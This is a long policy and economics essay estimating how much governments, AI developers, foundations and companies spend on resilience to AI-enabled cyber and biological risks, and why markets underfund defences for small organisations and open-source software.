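Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell about 10% from 29,508 on 18 August to early December. The broader Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% on 5 November alone (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending, what they would earn from it and whether politicians would slow the building of data centres.

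These worries are more about profits than the technology. AI could become as capable as its developers hope while competition passes most of the gains to customers. Interest rates also affect share prices, since a rise in real rates from 1.65% to 2.65% cuts the present value of profits due in 20 years by about 18%. Investors would also pay less for shares if they had come to fear extinction, but nothing in the Reuters account suggests that they have.

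Comparing shares with bonds helps only a little. If investors had lost faith in AI-driven growth, real yields should have fallen along with shares. The ten-year yield did fall between early October and late November, even though the Federal Reserve was preparing to raise short-term rates (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Bond Buyers Are Pulling the 10-Year Treasury Yield Lower*). But investors often buy government bonds when shares fall, whatever the reason, and by early December the yield was higher again while the Nasdaq 100 was lower.

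High share prices are ambiguous as well. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, argues that people may buy AI shares because they are afraid of AI, as a kind of insurance against losing their livelihoods to it. (Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve, designed the argument and had AI agents write most of the paper.) In Chen's main example, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household can consume a quarter less than before. An extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to the household. AI companies' dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by only a fifth.

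If investors put the yearly chance of such a leap at 0.1%, AI shares and other shares both cost about 10 times their yearly dividend. At a 1% chance, AI shares cost 26.5 times their dividend and other shares 13.3 times. If one leap in five would cause extinction, the gap narrows, with AI shares at 20.5 times and other shares at 12, because no share pays dividends after extinction. AI shares provide only incomplete insurance, since much of the gain would go to founders and to private companies whose shares ordinary investors can't buy.

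The figures depend on assumptions that nobody can check, such as how much the household would lose. Technology shares have outpaced the wider market since 2015, which fits the model, but this is partly because their companies' profits grew faster. Still, if Chen's mechanism matters at all, a high price for AI shares may reflect both hope of profits and fear of losing work, and a fall could mean that either had faded.

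### What a correct price would pay for

Buying AI shares out of fear may protect the buyer's income, but it doesn't make a hospital's computers harder to break into or help anyone detect a pathogen. It also lowers AI companies' cost of raising money. Even if every investor knew exactly when general AI would arrive and what it would do, they would still invest in whatever let them collect some of the gains, such as chips, data centres, power stations and AI companies, and would fund defences only if people would pay for them.

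Suppose a company could build an AI-run security service for hospitals for $100 million. The service would save the hospitals $300 million in losses, in today's money, and the company could charge them half of that. A network of pathogen sensors would also cost $100 million and would prevent $2 billion of harm, but its owner could sell the data for only $20 million. Investors who judge the danger correctly would fund the security service and reject the sensors, even though the sensors would prevent nearly seven times as much harm.

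Suppose investors underestimate the danger by half. They expect the security service to earn $75 million and the sensors $10 million, so they fund neither. If they corrected their mistake, they would fund the security service, but the sensors would still be $80 million short. Better forecasts of AI can therefore increase private spending on resilience, but mostly on defences that already have paying customers.

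Investors would spend too little even on preventing extinction, although extinction would make all their investments worthless. Suppose $1 billion of research would lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and the world's financial assets are worth $300 trillion. The research would add $300 billion to the expected value of those assets. But a fund that owned $100 billion of them would gain only $100 million, a tenth of the research's cost, so it would have no financial reason to pay for the research itself.

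Investors who priced general AI correctly would therefore pay mostly for defences that already sell, such as security software, backup power and subscriptions to information about current attacks. They would probably also fund fraud filters for banks and AI developers' protection of their own models against theft. They would still put little money into pathogen surveillance, vaccines for future pathogens, repairs to free software, public tools for tracing attacks, or protection for clinics and small towns that can't afford to buy it. A government could pay for these, and would have more money to do so if Kung and colleagues are right about AI and tax revenue.

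## Who is paying for resilience now, and how much

Organisations spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on their own security. AI developers, charitable foundations and governments spend far less on protecting other people from AI-driven risks. Their largest announcements in 2026 total about $2 billion, and roughly two-thirds of that is free or cheap use of AI models, with some training and support, rather than money.

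### What organisations spend on security

The market research firm Gartner (2025) put world spending on information security at $193 billion in 2024 and $213 billion in 2025. Its latest forecast for 2026 is $247.5 billion, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Security vendors are outgrowing Gartner’s 12.7% forecast*. About 38% of that pays for services, such as consultants and outside monitoring teams, and the rest buys software and equipment.

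IDC, a rival firm, has higher figures. *Global Security Spend to Exceed $300 Billion in 2026* (Perini and Soltysik, 2026) forecast $308 billion for the year. IDC now expects spending to rise 12.4% to $361.9 billion in 2027, which implies about $322 billion for 2026. The two firms presumably define the market differently, so the best estimate is a range of roughly $250 billion to $320 billion. Central governments are among the largest buyers in IDC's data, so adding public cybersecurity budgets to these totals would count some money twice.

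Rising security sales are weak evidence that organisations are better protected. Gartner attributes part of the growth in firewall sales to higher prices, because manufacturers are passing on the cost of memory chips, and a company that pays more for the same firewall is no safer. The web page *security market vs buyer budget growth* compares market growth of about 12% with average growth of only 4% in security chiefs' budgets, based on a survey of 587 respondents, though the survey may miss security spending by other departments. IDC reports that 37% of organisations say their investment in cyber-resilience still can't prevent or mitigate losses, but the figure comes from a page selling sponsorships to security vendors, who benefit when buyers are worried.

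Organisations would have spent most of this money without advanced AI. Gartner has a narrower category, "securing AI", which covers tools that protect an organisation's own AI systems, for example by controlling which AI services employees can use. Gartner (2026) forecasts that this spending will rise 83%, from about $1.5 billion in 2025 to $2.8 billion in 2026, and reach $4.8 billion in 2027. IDC's figure for securing AI in 2027 is $58.3 billion, about 12 times as much, probably because the two firms define the category differently.

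Relabelling can make AI-related spending look even larger. Another Gartner category counts ordinary security products that now include AI features. Gartner expects this category to grow by about $155 billion, from about $50 billion in 2026, a fifth of the market, to $204.5 billion by 2030, according to Software Strategies Blog's *AI security market size forecasts for 2030 split into two markets*. But it expects the whole market to grow by only $125 billion, so at least $30 billion of the category's growth must come from money that organisations already spend on security. For example, if a company renews its virus scanner and the new version has an AI assistant, the whole bill moves into the AI category.

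A company that buys a better email filter because of AI-written phishing is also paying for resilience to AI, but neither firm counts such purchases separately. The security market's growth rate rose from about 10% in 2025 to 12.7% in 2026. If AI-enabled attacks caused all of that acceleration, they would account for about $6 billion of spending in 2026. This is a very rough guess, since more expensive memory chips explain some of the acceleration and AI may have contributed to the earlier growth too.

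### Credits from AI developers

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised use of the company's cybersecurity models, along with training, technical support and partnerships. The recipients will include water and electricity suppliers, local governments, non-profits and banks, starting in the United States (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools*). OpenAI will also run a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which sends warnings about cyberattacks to thousands of American public bodies.

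Coker describes the $1 billion as money OpenAI will spend, while Fadilpašić (2026) calls it "AI credits" in the headline of *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*. Credits let recipients use a model for free, up to a set value. Coker gives no end date for the pledge and doesn't say how it is divided between credits and staff time.

A credit's list price can be much higher than what it costs the developer to provide. Suppose a developer gives a water company $1 million of credits, and each dollar of credit used costs the developer 40 cents in computing. If the water company uses half of them, the developer has spent $200,000. The benefit could be much larger if the model finds a flaw that would have let an attacker stop the pumps, or nothing if the company has no engineer to fix what the model finds. OpenAI's training and technical support could help with that, and may be worth more to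 a small utility than the credits. The developer may also gain, because an organisation that learns to use its models for free may later pay for them.

Most other support from developers also comes as access to models:

- OpenAI will give Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab £100 million in computing and model credits. Anthropic will give it up to £100 million in credits, access to models and technical help.
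- OpenAI's cybersecurity grant programme began as a $1 million initiative. In February 2026 the company shifted it towards large-scale use of its models and committed $10 million in credits, according to Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*.
- OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers vetted developers and US government partners access to a biology model.
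- Anthropic's Project Glasswing helps defenders find flaws in widely used software.

Leading developers and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with just over $10 million to give grants to outside researchers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a project at the California Institute of Technology to detect dangerous proteins and several projects on monitoring or testing AI models.

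Developers also spend money to make their own models safer and protect them from theft. Much of that work changes the models instead of helping society adapt to them, so it should be counted separately from spending on resilience.

### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI, has made the largest philanthropic promise in this field. It has published three figures that are easy to confuse.

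The OpenAI Foundation describes $25 billion as an initial commitment to two programmes, AI resilience and curing diseases. It does not say how it will divide the money between them, and Zaremba says only that the money will come "in the years ahead". Resilience would receive $1.25 billion a year if the Foundation gave it half the money over ten years, or $125 million a year if it gave a tenth over 20 years.

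In March 2026 Taylor, the OpenAI Foundation's chair, promised at least $1 billion over the following year. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* divides this among four programmes, one of which is AI resilience, and says that it includes early spending towards the $25 billion. In June, Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants. Adding the three figures would therefore count some of the money two or three times.

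Of these figures, only the $130 million belongs entirely to the AI resilience programme. That programme covers model safety and AI's effects on young people as well as biological and cyber defence, so only part of the money will pay for resilience as defined here. The Foundation's pages do not show that it has paid any of these grants, though it may have paid some since June.

The OpenAI Foundation's grants to community groups may do good, but they are not mainly for defence against AI-enabled harm. The Foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 organisations in December 2025 and a further $9.5 million later (OpenAI Foundation, *Update on the People-First AI Fund*). On 1 October 2026 it announced another $50 million for 163 non-profits working in community services, the arts and local journalism (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

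In October 2025, ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative. That comes to about $100 million a year, only part of which is for security. The rest is for democracy, education, culture and work.

### Britain's £600 million

Britain's government announced a package of AI funding on 24 October 2026. Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, puts the total at around £600 million. Despite the headline, about a third of the money is for purposes other than security. The aims listed in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) include protecting against threats, spreading the benefits of AI and expanding British AI companies.

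The table uses the breakdown in EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).

| Programme | £ million |
|---|---|
| **Security** | **415** |
| AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models | 120 |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | 100 |
| Centre to find flaws in critical computer systems | 70 |
| Tracking dangerous pathogens and developing countermeasures | 65 |
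| National Cyber Shield, to protect critical infrastructure | 60 |
| **Industry, research and other support** | **206** |
| Investment fund for British AI companies | 60 |
| AI research and procurement | 60 |
| Local AI partnerships | 30 |
| Research on AI's economic effects | 23 |
| Chip-design academy | 18 |
| Prize for uses of AI in public policy, starting with health care | 15 |

Even the £415 million includes some industrial support. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) explains that the Cyber Shield's £60 million contains a £25 million fund for British AI and cybersecurity companies. The AI Security Institute's work is closer to making AI models safer than to preparing society, and excluding its funding leaves £295 million for biological and cyber defence. The developers' £200 million in credits and support is separate from these sums.

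EconoTimes gives no period for the security programmes. If the government spends the £415 million over three years, that is about £138 million a year. Dunya News reports that Anthropic's operating expenses were more than $12 billion in the previous year, which is about 15 times the whole package.

Broad programmes are harder to classify. The government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* aims to improve cyber resilience, but also to raise productivity in the health service and add computing capacity. Nobody can say how much of the £100 million is for resilience until the government chooses the winners.

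The package came at the end of a week in which software flaws forced government websites across Europe offline. That week, according to Stan, Britain's AI minister also said AI had found 500 previously unknown flaws in public-sector systems. The government was therefore partly reacting to attacks and partly preparing for new ones. The biological programmes are the clearest example of preparation.

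### American cuts and a small European reserve

The United States has cut or proposed cutting some of the public programmes that resilience to AI depends on. In August 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The White House's budget request for fiscal year 2026 proposed cutting nearly $500 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's budget of about $3 billion, though Congress decides how much the agency gets. Neither sum was specifically for AI, but each is close to the value of Britain's entire security package.

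The same agency stopped funding MS-ISAC at the end of September 2025, so OpenAI's pilot with the group a year later adds private help where federal funding had ended. Counting only the new pledge would show an increase in support, even if MS-ISAC had fewer resources overall.

The European Union agreed in August 2025 to give its cybersecurity agency €36 million over three years to run a reserve of private companies that can help after a large cyberattack. That is €12 million a year for the whole bloc. EU countries also have their own budgets for such work.

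### A cautious total

The ledger below converts pounds to dollars at the rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gives £120 million as $161 million. The last column rests on three assumptions, chosen to make the announcements roughly comparable: support from developers costs them half its announced value, promises without a reported period run for three years, and the Foundation's full $130 million is one year's spending.

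| Payer | What it buys | Amount | Period | Form | Cautious yearly figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All organisations | General cybersecurity | $213 billion, then $247.5 billion | 2025, 2026 | Cash (estimate and forecast) | Not counted, as most is unrelated to AI |
| Organisations using AI | Protection of their own AI systems | $1.5 billion, then $2.8 billion | 2025, 2026 | Cash (estimate and forecast) | $2.8 billion |
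| OpenAI | Cyber defence for essential services | $1 billion | Not reported | Subsidised access, training and support | $167 million |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Models for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab | Up to $268 million | Not reported | Credits, access and support | $45 million |
| OpenAI | Models for cyber defenders | $10 million | Not reported | Credits | $2 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | AI resilience programme | More than $130 million | Not reported | Grants being finalised in June 2026 | $130 million |
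| OpenAI Foundation | Community groups | $100 million | 2025 and 2026 | Cash grants | Not counted |
| British government | Four security programmes | $557 million | Not reported | Promised public money | $186 million |
| British government | Industry, research and other support | $276 million | Partly over three years | Promised public money | Not counted |
| European Union | Help after large cyberattacks | €36 million | Three years | Public money | Not counted, as it is not specific to AI |

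The counted items come to about $3.4 billion a year, or $4.8 billion at their announced values. A cautious estimate of identifiable spending on AI-driven risks is therefore $3 billion to $5 billion a year. About 84% of the $3.4 billion comes from organisations protecting their own AI systems. The rest, about $530 million a year, comes from developers, the OpenAI Foundation and the British government, and much of it may not have been spent yet.

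The total leaves out smaller foundations, most governments and developers' spending on their own models. It also leaves out ordinary security products that organisations bought because of AI-enabled attacks. Adding the rough guess of $6 billion for those would bring it to about $10 billion. Using IDC's definition of securing AI, which implies about $42 billion in 2026, would make the total several times larger again, but the extra money would still mostly protect whoever spent it.

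### Compared with spending on AI itself

The world is spending far more on AI infrastructure than on cybersecurity. Gartner estimates that AI infrastructure spending will be $1.563 trillion in 2026 and $2.397 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Gartner Forecasts Global AI Spending Will Reach $4.05 Trillion in 2027* (2026). The largest part is servers designed for AI, at $527.6 billion in 2026, and Gartner attributes the growth in this spending to cloud companies building infrastructure. The increase in total infrastructure spending from 2026 to 2027 alone would be $834 billion, more than two and a half times world cybersecurity spending in 2026, even by IDC's higher figure.

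For every $1,000 invested in AI infrastructure in 2026, a cautious estimate is that $2 to $3 goes toward resilience to AI-driven risks. Developers, the OpenAI Foundation and the British government contribute about 34 cents of that. The difference reflects where companies expect to make money and how little governments and donors have added so far.

The right amount to spend on a defence depends on how much harm the next dollar would prevent, so the ratio of defence spending to AI infrastructure spending does not measure a shortfall. If the price of AI chips doubled, companies might spend far more on infrastructure, and the ratio would fall even though nobody would be less safe. A cheap software fix can prevent enormous losses. The two categories of spending also overlap, because some of the new servers will run models that defenders use.

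Jones's simulations of spending to reduce extinction risk, including AI safety research, are a better benchmark. In about two-thirds of them, the best amount was at least 1% of GDP, or more than $1 trillion a year worldwide. Identifiable spending of $3 billion to $5 billion is less than 0.01% of world GDP, so actual spending would fall far short of that amount even if the ledger had missed nine-tenths of the money. In nearly all the other simulations, the best amount was zero, in which case the argument for spending more would have to rest on harms short of extinction.

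## Whether the cybersecurity industry protects those who need it

Cybersecurity is the part of resilience that private buyers already pay for on a large scale. Attacks happen every day, and the victims often buy the protection themselves, so this is where markets should be most likely to supply enough defence against AI-enabled harm.

### The case for leaving it to the market

A successful attack can cost its victim millions of dollars, and sometimes more than a billion. *Who Pays?*, Surnow's analysis for the American think tank CSIS, lists ransoms of $4.4 million from the fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million from the casino operator Caesars in 2023 and $19 million from the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges in 2026. Victims also lose business and pay for lawyers and repairs. In 2017, attackers stole data on about 148 million Americans from Equifax, which keeps records of people's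 borrowing. By Surnow's figures, this cost the company at least $1.8 billion, including $1 billion for security improvements that a court ordered.

A vendor that can prevent such losses cheaply can sell that protection, and AI lowers its costs. In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point to the history of automated tools for finding software flaws. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes. These tools find flaws on a scale no person could match, and criminals could always download them for free. But they became mainly defensive tools, because defenders paid for much of their development and could run them with deeper access to their own systems.

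AI models help find flaws, and according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), they also make it cheaper to understand unfamiliar code, prove that a flaw matters and draft a fix. Bono summarizes Heitzenrater's RAND paper, *The Winning Economics of Cybersecurity in an Age of Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as arguing that AI may reduce attackers' advantage under the right conditions.

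A mathematical result by Garfinkel and Dafoe also gives some reason for optimism. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes how, when both sides invest more, attackers gain at first but defenders gain later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find the same share of them independently. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders have missed. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, attackers can use 9 on average. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50%, then falls to 9 at 90% and about 1 at 99%. Optimists hope that AI will soon push both sides towards the top of this range. The calculation assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find and add no new ones, which most defenders don't manage.

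### What happened when defenders got Mythos first

The best evidence for the optimists comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its public rivals at finding and exploiting software flaws, to launch partners including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 of these firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from using any of its models.

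The Glasswing firms' disclosures of flaws rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month on top of an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. Before the launch, the average firm published about 4 flaws a month that its own staff were known to have found, and afterwards it published 32.

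Mosk found no slowdown in fixes for disclosed flaws, either at the vendors or at the Linux distributions that pass fixes on to users, even though so many discoveries could have overwhelmed the people writing them. Attackers did not seem to benefit from the extra disclosures either. Before the launch, they exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms' share, mainly because fewer of the flaws were already under attack when the firms disclosed them.

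Some of the benefit also reached other companies. Many independent researchers earn bounties by reporting flaws to large vendors, and they now had to compete with Mythos. Those who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

Two details make these results less impressive. The share of flaws that attackers exploited fell, but the number did not change, so the firms' customers may have faced as many attacks as before. The Glasswing firms' disclosures also rose by only about 40% relative to 26 other large firms outside China, a smaller increase than relative to the Chinese firms. However, Mosk had to end the comparison with the 26 firms in May because some of them may have gained access to Mythos after that.

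Fixing may still be a bottleneck for flaws that nobody has disclosed yet. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 flaws would take the partners 21 months. They do not have that long, because Britain's AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese models performed on cyber tasks like American models released four to seven months earlier.

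Investors expected security companies to do well. Surnow notes that shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and others rose in the months after Anthropic announced Glasswing. Vendors promised to turn the new models into products, as Palo Alto Networks did in *Weaponized Intelligence*. The company's chief executive had said in December 2025 that attackers would deploy AI faster than defenders, a warning that Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2025) called partly a sales pitch.

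Buyers' response is less clear, because rising prices explain some of the recent growth in security spending. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged company boards to act within months rather than years, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*. This suggests the agencies thought boards were moving too slowly.

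### When someone else bears the loss

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer, argued that security often fails because the people who could prevent a loss are not the people who suffer it. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Anderson and Tyler Moore give the example of cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong or refund the money, whereas in Britain the customer usually had to prove the bank wrong. British bank staff knew that complaints were unlikely to succeed and became careless, and British banks suffered more fraud than American banks despite spending more on security.

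Comparing two countries' banks shows how security sales can grow while protection lags. A bank that can blame its customers may buy equipment that helps it win disputes instead of equipment that prevents fraud. The comparison isn't proof, because the banks also differ in other ways.

The Equifax breach had a similar cause. Equifax earns its money mainly from lenders and other businesses, so most of the people whose records it lost had never chosen to deal with it. Murphy and Stone put its payout to them at $380 million or more, or at least about $2.60 per person. If the average person lost more than that, counting the hours spent guarding against identity theft, Equifax didn't pay for all the harm. It spent far more on repairing its own systems, but the prospect of that expense had not been enough to make it careful, even though an internal audit years earlier had listed eight problems with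 how it installed security updates and a direct competitor, Experian, had suffered a breach of similar size.

WannaCry, a malicious program that spread between computers in 2017 and locked their files, caused more than $4 billion in economic losses, about 16,000 times the roughly $250,000 that victims paid in ransom. It also harmed patients in Britain by disrupting National Health Service hospitals. Microsoft had released a free fix two months earlier, so the victims' main problem was that they had not installed it. Organisations that delayed put other organisations' computers at risk as well as their own.

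### Buyers cannot tell what they are getting

Anderson and Moore also describe security software as a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for a market, such as used cars, where sellers know much more about quality than buyers do. Suppose half of all email filters are good, worth $100,000 a year to a buyer and costing $70,000 to provide. The other half are bad, worth $20,000 and costing $10,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $60,000. Vendors of good filters lose money at that price and leave the market. Buyers then realise that only bad filters remain and pay no more than $20,000, so vendors still sell bad filters but nobody can buy a good one, even though good filters are worth more to buyers than they cost to provide.

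Buyers learn little from experience about whether a security product works, because serious breaches are rare for any one company. Suppose a firm has a 4% yearly chance of a serious breach, and a good product would halve it. Over five years, the firm has a 90% chance of avoiding a breach with the good product and an 82% chance with a useless one, so most buyers of the useless product will be satisfied with it.

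There is fairly strong evidence that buyers struggle to judge quality. The National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, note in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) that cybersecurity lacks reliable metrics. Murphy and Stone think an outsider could hardly have guessed how bad Equifax's security was, although one audit had scored it "zero out of ten". Even public data can mislead. A software company that doubles the number of flaws it discloses may have bad code, or it may be searching harder, as the Glasswing firms were.

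The market for good products has not collapsed, although Akerlof's logic, in its pure form, implies that it would. Large buyers can hire experts to test what they buy, and vendors have reputations to protect. But a small clinic with no security staff has to trust the salesperson or choose a brand it has heard of.

### Which side AI helps more

Researchers disagree about whether AI will favour attack or defence. Lohn (2025), writing for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says there is no single answer, because both sides have many goals and many ways to reach them. For example, AI will create more software to defend, but may also replace some of the human weaknesses that attackers now exploit.

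According to the National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, attackers will probably benefit first, because AI reduces the time, skill and effort an attack takes. Sulmeyer's *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) similarly argues that a shortage of experts has been the main limit on what cyberattacks can achieve, and that AI eases that shortage. Computing costs may add to the attackers' advantage. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that a defender may not be able to afford to run the best models on every system, while an attacker can concentrate on one.

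Attackers face limits too. The Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* points out that criminals who use AI to send more phishing emails will gradually run out of good targets, because only some employees reveal enough about themselves online to make a personalized email convincing.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating defence as a single task. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* models the search for a flaw as a race. If attackers find a flaw at an average rate A and defenders at a rate D, the chance that attackers find it first is

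A/(A + D).

Suppose attackers would take a year on average to find a software flaw and defenders would take four months. Attackers would then find it first a quarter of the time, and that share would stay the same if AI made both sides six times as fast. But a hospital is protected only once it installs the fix, and one that takes 60 days to do so may still take 60 days. Meanwhile, attackers can use AI to study the published fix and work out how to attack everyone who has not installed it.

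Surnow reports that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use in attacks fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. A company that took two weeks to install updates would have been well ahead of the typical attacker in 2018, but would now be more than 12 days behind. Most late updates still do no harm because, by Mosk's count, attackers exploit only about 1% of disclosed flaws within three months. Nobody knows whether that percentage will stay low once writing an exploit costs almost nothing.

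### Organisations that were too small to attack

Many organisations barely defend themselves, so the balance between attack and defence hardly matters for them. Murphy and Stone call these trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, have few security staff and patch slowly. In a 2025 British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

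Small public utilities have similar problems. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in May 2024 that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic legal requirements to assess risks and plan for emergencies. Some had never changed the default passwords on their equipment.

Murphy and Stone argue that weak protection often made financial sense. Attacks required skilled people, who were scarce and could often earn a good living legally. Those who turned to crime risked arrest. Vulnerable organisations far outnumbered the criminals able to attack them, so most escaped. Managers who saw no attack one year had no reason to spend more the next.

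AI weakens each of these limits. It can do much of the work, it lets less skilled people attack, and it removes some of the habits and reused code that investigators use to identify culprits. Suppose a criminal could extort $20,000 from a clinic, but an attack takes $15,000 worth of skilled labour. The attack is worth trying only if it has more than a 75% chance of success, so the clinic can deter criminals by stopping more than one attack in four. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the attack is worth trying at any chance above 5%, and the same clinic has to stop more than 19 attacks in 20.

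Murphy and Stone accept that companies tend to spend much more on security after an attack, but give reasons to think it will be too late for these organisations to buy more protection once they see the danger. If thousands of organisations are attacked in the same year, they will compete for the same few security experts. Replacing old systems can also take years, however much money is available. They also cite a 2014 study of American healthcare by Kwon and Johnson, which found that voluntary investment before a breach was the best predictor of good security, ahead of spending prompted by a breach.

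Renting software may help more than hiring experts, because a cloud provider installs fixes for all its customers. This works well for email and accounting, but less well for equipment such as the controllers that run pumps or factory machines. After a serious flaw in shared encryption software was disclosed in 2014, owners of some industrial equipment waited weeks for the manufacturer to pass on the fix, and those whose manufacturer had gone out of business never received it.

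### Who bears the cost of AI-enabled attacks

Surnow expects small firms and foreign firms to suffer most. Criminals after large ransoms prefer wealthy companies, particularly in finance, health care, manufacturing and law, but these companies can also afford the best protection. A loss that a large company could absorb might bankrupt a small one. Customers would pay higher prices, and some markets could lose competitors.

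Access to the best models has followed the same pattern. For the first two months, only about 50 organisations could use Mythos. In June, access expanded to about 200, most of them multinational companies. The United States alone has about 50,000 community water systems. Even if a small organisation got access, it might lack the money to run the model or the staff to act on the results. OpenAI's later pledge of subsidised models and training should help some of them with both problems.

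Surnow's forecast is based on who can afford protection, not on measured losses by size of firm, so it could be wrong about how unevenly the costs will fall. But people with quite different views agree about who is exposed. In *Cyber resilience was always the goal. Frontier AI makes it urgent*, Spokoiny says that mid-sized, small and public organisations are often at greater risk, though Spokoiny works for a security vendor that would gain if those organisations bought more. Kapoor and Narayanan are optimistic about defensive tools, but they name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended and say that efforts such as Glasswing are not enough. CSIS, in its strategy for cyber defenders, concludes that large technology companies have the motive and the means to protect themselves, while small firms and local utilities need outside help and public money.

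If a shop skips updates, understands the risk and would lose only its own money, its weak security is not a market failure, and society has no special reason to prevent it. But patients suffer when a cyberattack forces a hospital to cancel operations, and a small supplier's hijacked account can let criminals into a hundred customers' networks. The case for public money is strongest where the organisation is poor and much of the harm would fall on other people.

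The industry could reach some of these organisations more cheaply. Surnow suggests that AI developers or trusted third parties could scan a client's network for flaws without giving the client the model itself. One security team could then serve hundreds of small customers, though they would still need somebody to make the repairs. Kapoor and Narayanan also want bounties for finding flaws to cover more than technology companies' products. Mosk's results suggest that researchers would respond, since they moved to other companies' code within months when large vendors' code became less profitable to search.

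### Cybersecurity compared with other AI risks

Cyberattacks happen often enough for buyers to learn from them. Their effects are often visible, and the organisation that could have prevented an attack usually bears much of the loss. The public record of flaws also let Mosk measure within months whether a new defensive tool was working. Few other AI risks have all of these features. A pathogen designed with AI might appear once in decades or never, and most of its victims would have no connection to whoever could have detected it.

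Success in cybersecurity is weak evidence that markets will deal with other dangers. Microsoft and Google found more flaws in their own products, but they had strong commercial reasons to look, so we can infer little from this about who will pay for pathogen sensors. Fraud is more similar to cybersecurity, at least where the law makes banks refund their customers, because a bank can count its losses each month and see whether a new filter reduces them.

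The cybersecurity market's failures carry over to pandemics better than its successes do, but not all of them carry over. Buyers' neglect of harm to other people should be worse for pandemics, because a larger share of the harm falls on others. Quality may be easier to judge, since regulators require trials before a company can sell a vaccine, whereas nobody has to show that an email filter works. Cyber defenders also face opponents who study each new defence and look for a way around it. A natural virus evolves but does not plan in this way, although a terrorist choosing which virus to build might.

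## Who pays to secure shared software and encryption

Microsoft and Google can recover the cost of securing their products from the people who buy them. Open-source software has no such buyers, because its licence lets anyone copy, use and change it for free. This makes it close to a pure public good. It makes up 70–90% of modern software, according to an estimate on OpenAI's *Daybreak* page. The scarce resource is the time of its maintainers, who check proposed changes and decide which go into the official version.

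Some maintainers are volunteers, but most funding for open-source software comes from employers who pay their staff to work on it. The *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report*, by GitHub, the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers, estimated that organisations put about $7.7 billion a year into open source, 86% of it as their workers' labour. Large companies pay engineers to improve Linux, for example, because their own products run on it. The bank in the 1,000-firm example paid for everyone's fix for the same reason. Self-interest works less well for small components that thousands of companies use without thinking about them. Charitable foundations and a few governments try to fill that gap, usually after something has gone wrong.

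### Heartbleed and Log4j

OpenSSL is a free library that websites use to encrypt their traffic. In April 2014 about half a million secure web servers were running a version with a flaw called Heartbleed. An attacker could send such a server a short word, claim it was thousands of letters long and ask the server to repeat it. The server would fill out its reply with whatever came next in its memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. Only one person worked on OpenSSL full-time, and the project received about $2,000 a year in donations. A widely repeated but rough estimate puts the cost of the clean-up at $500 million.

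Within weeks, 13 technology companies promised a total of $3.9 million over three years to a new Core Infrastructure Initiative, which paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. That total was less than 1% of the flaw's estimated cost.

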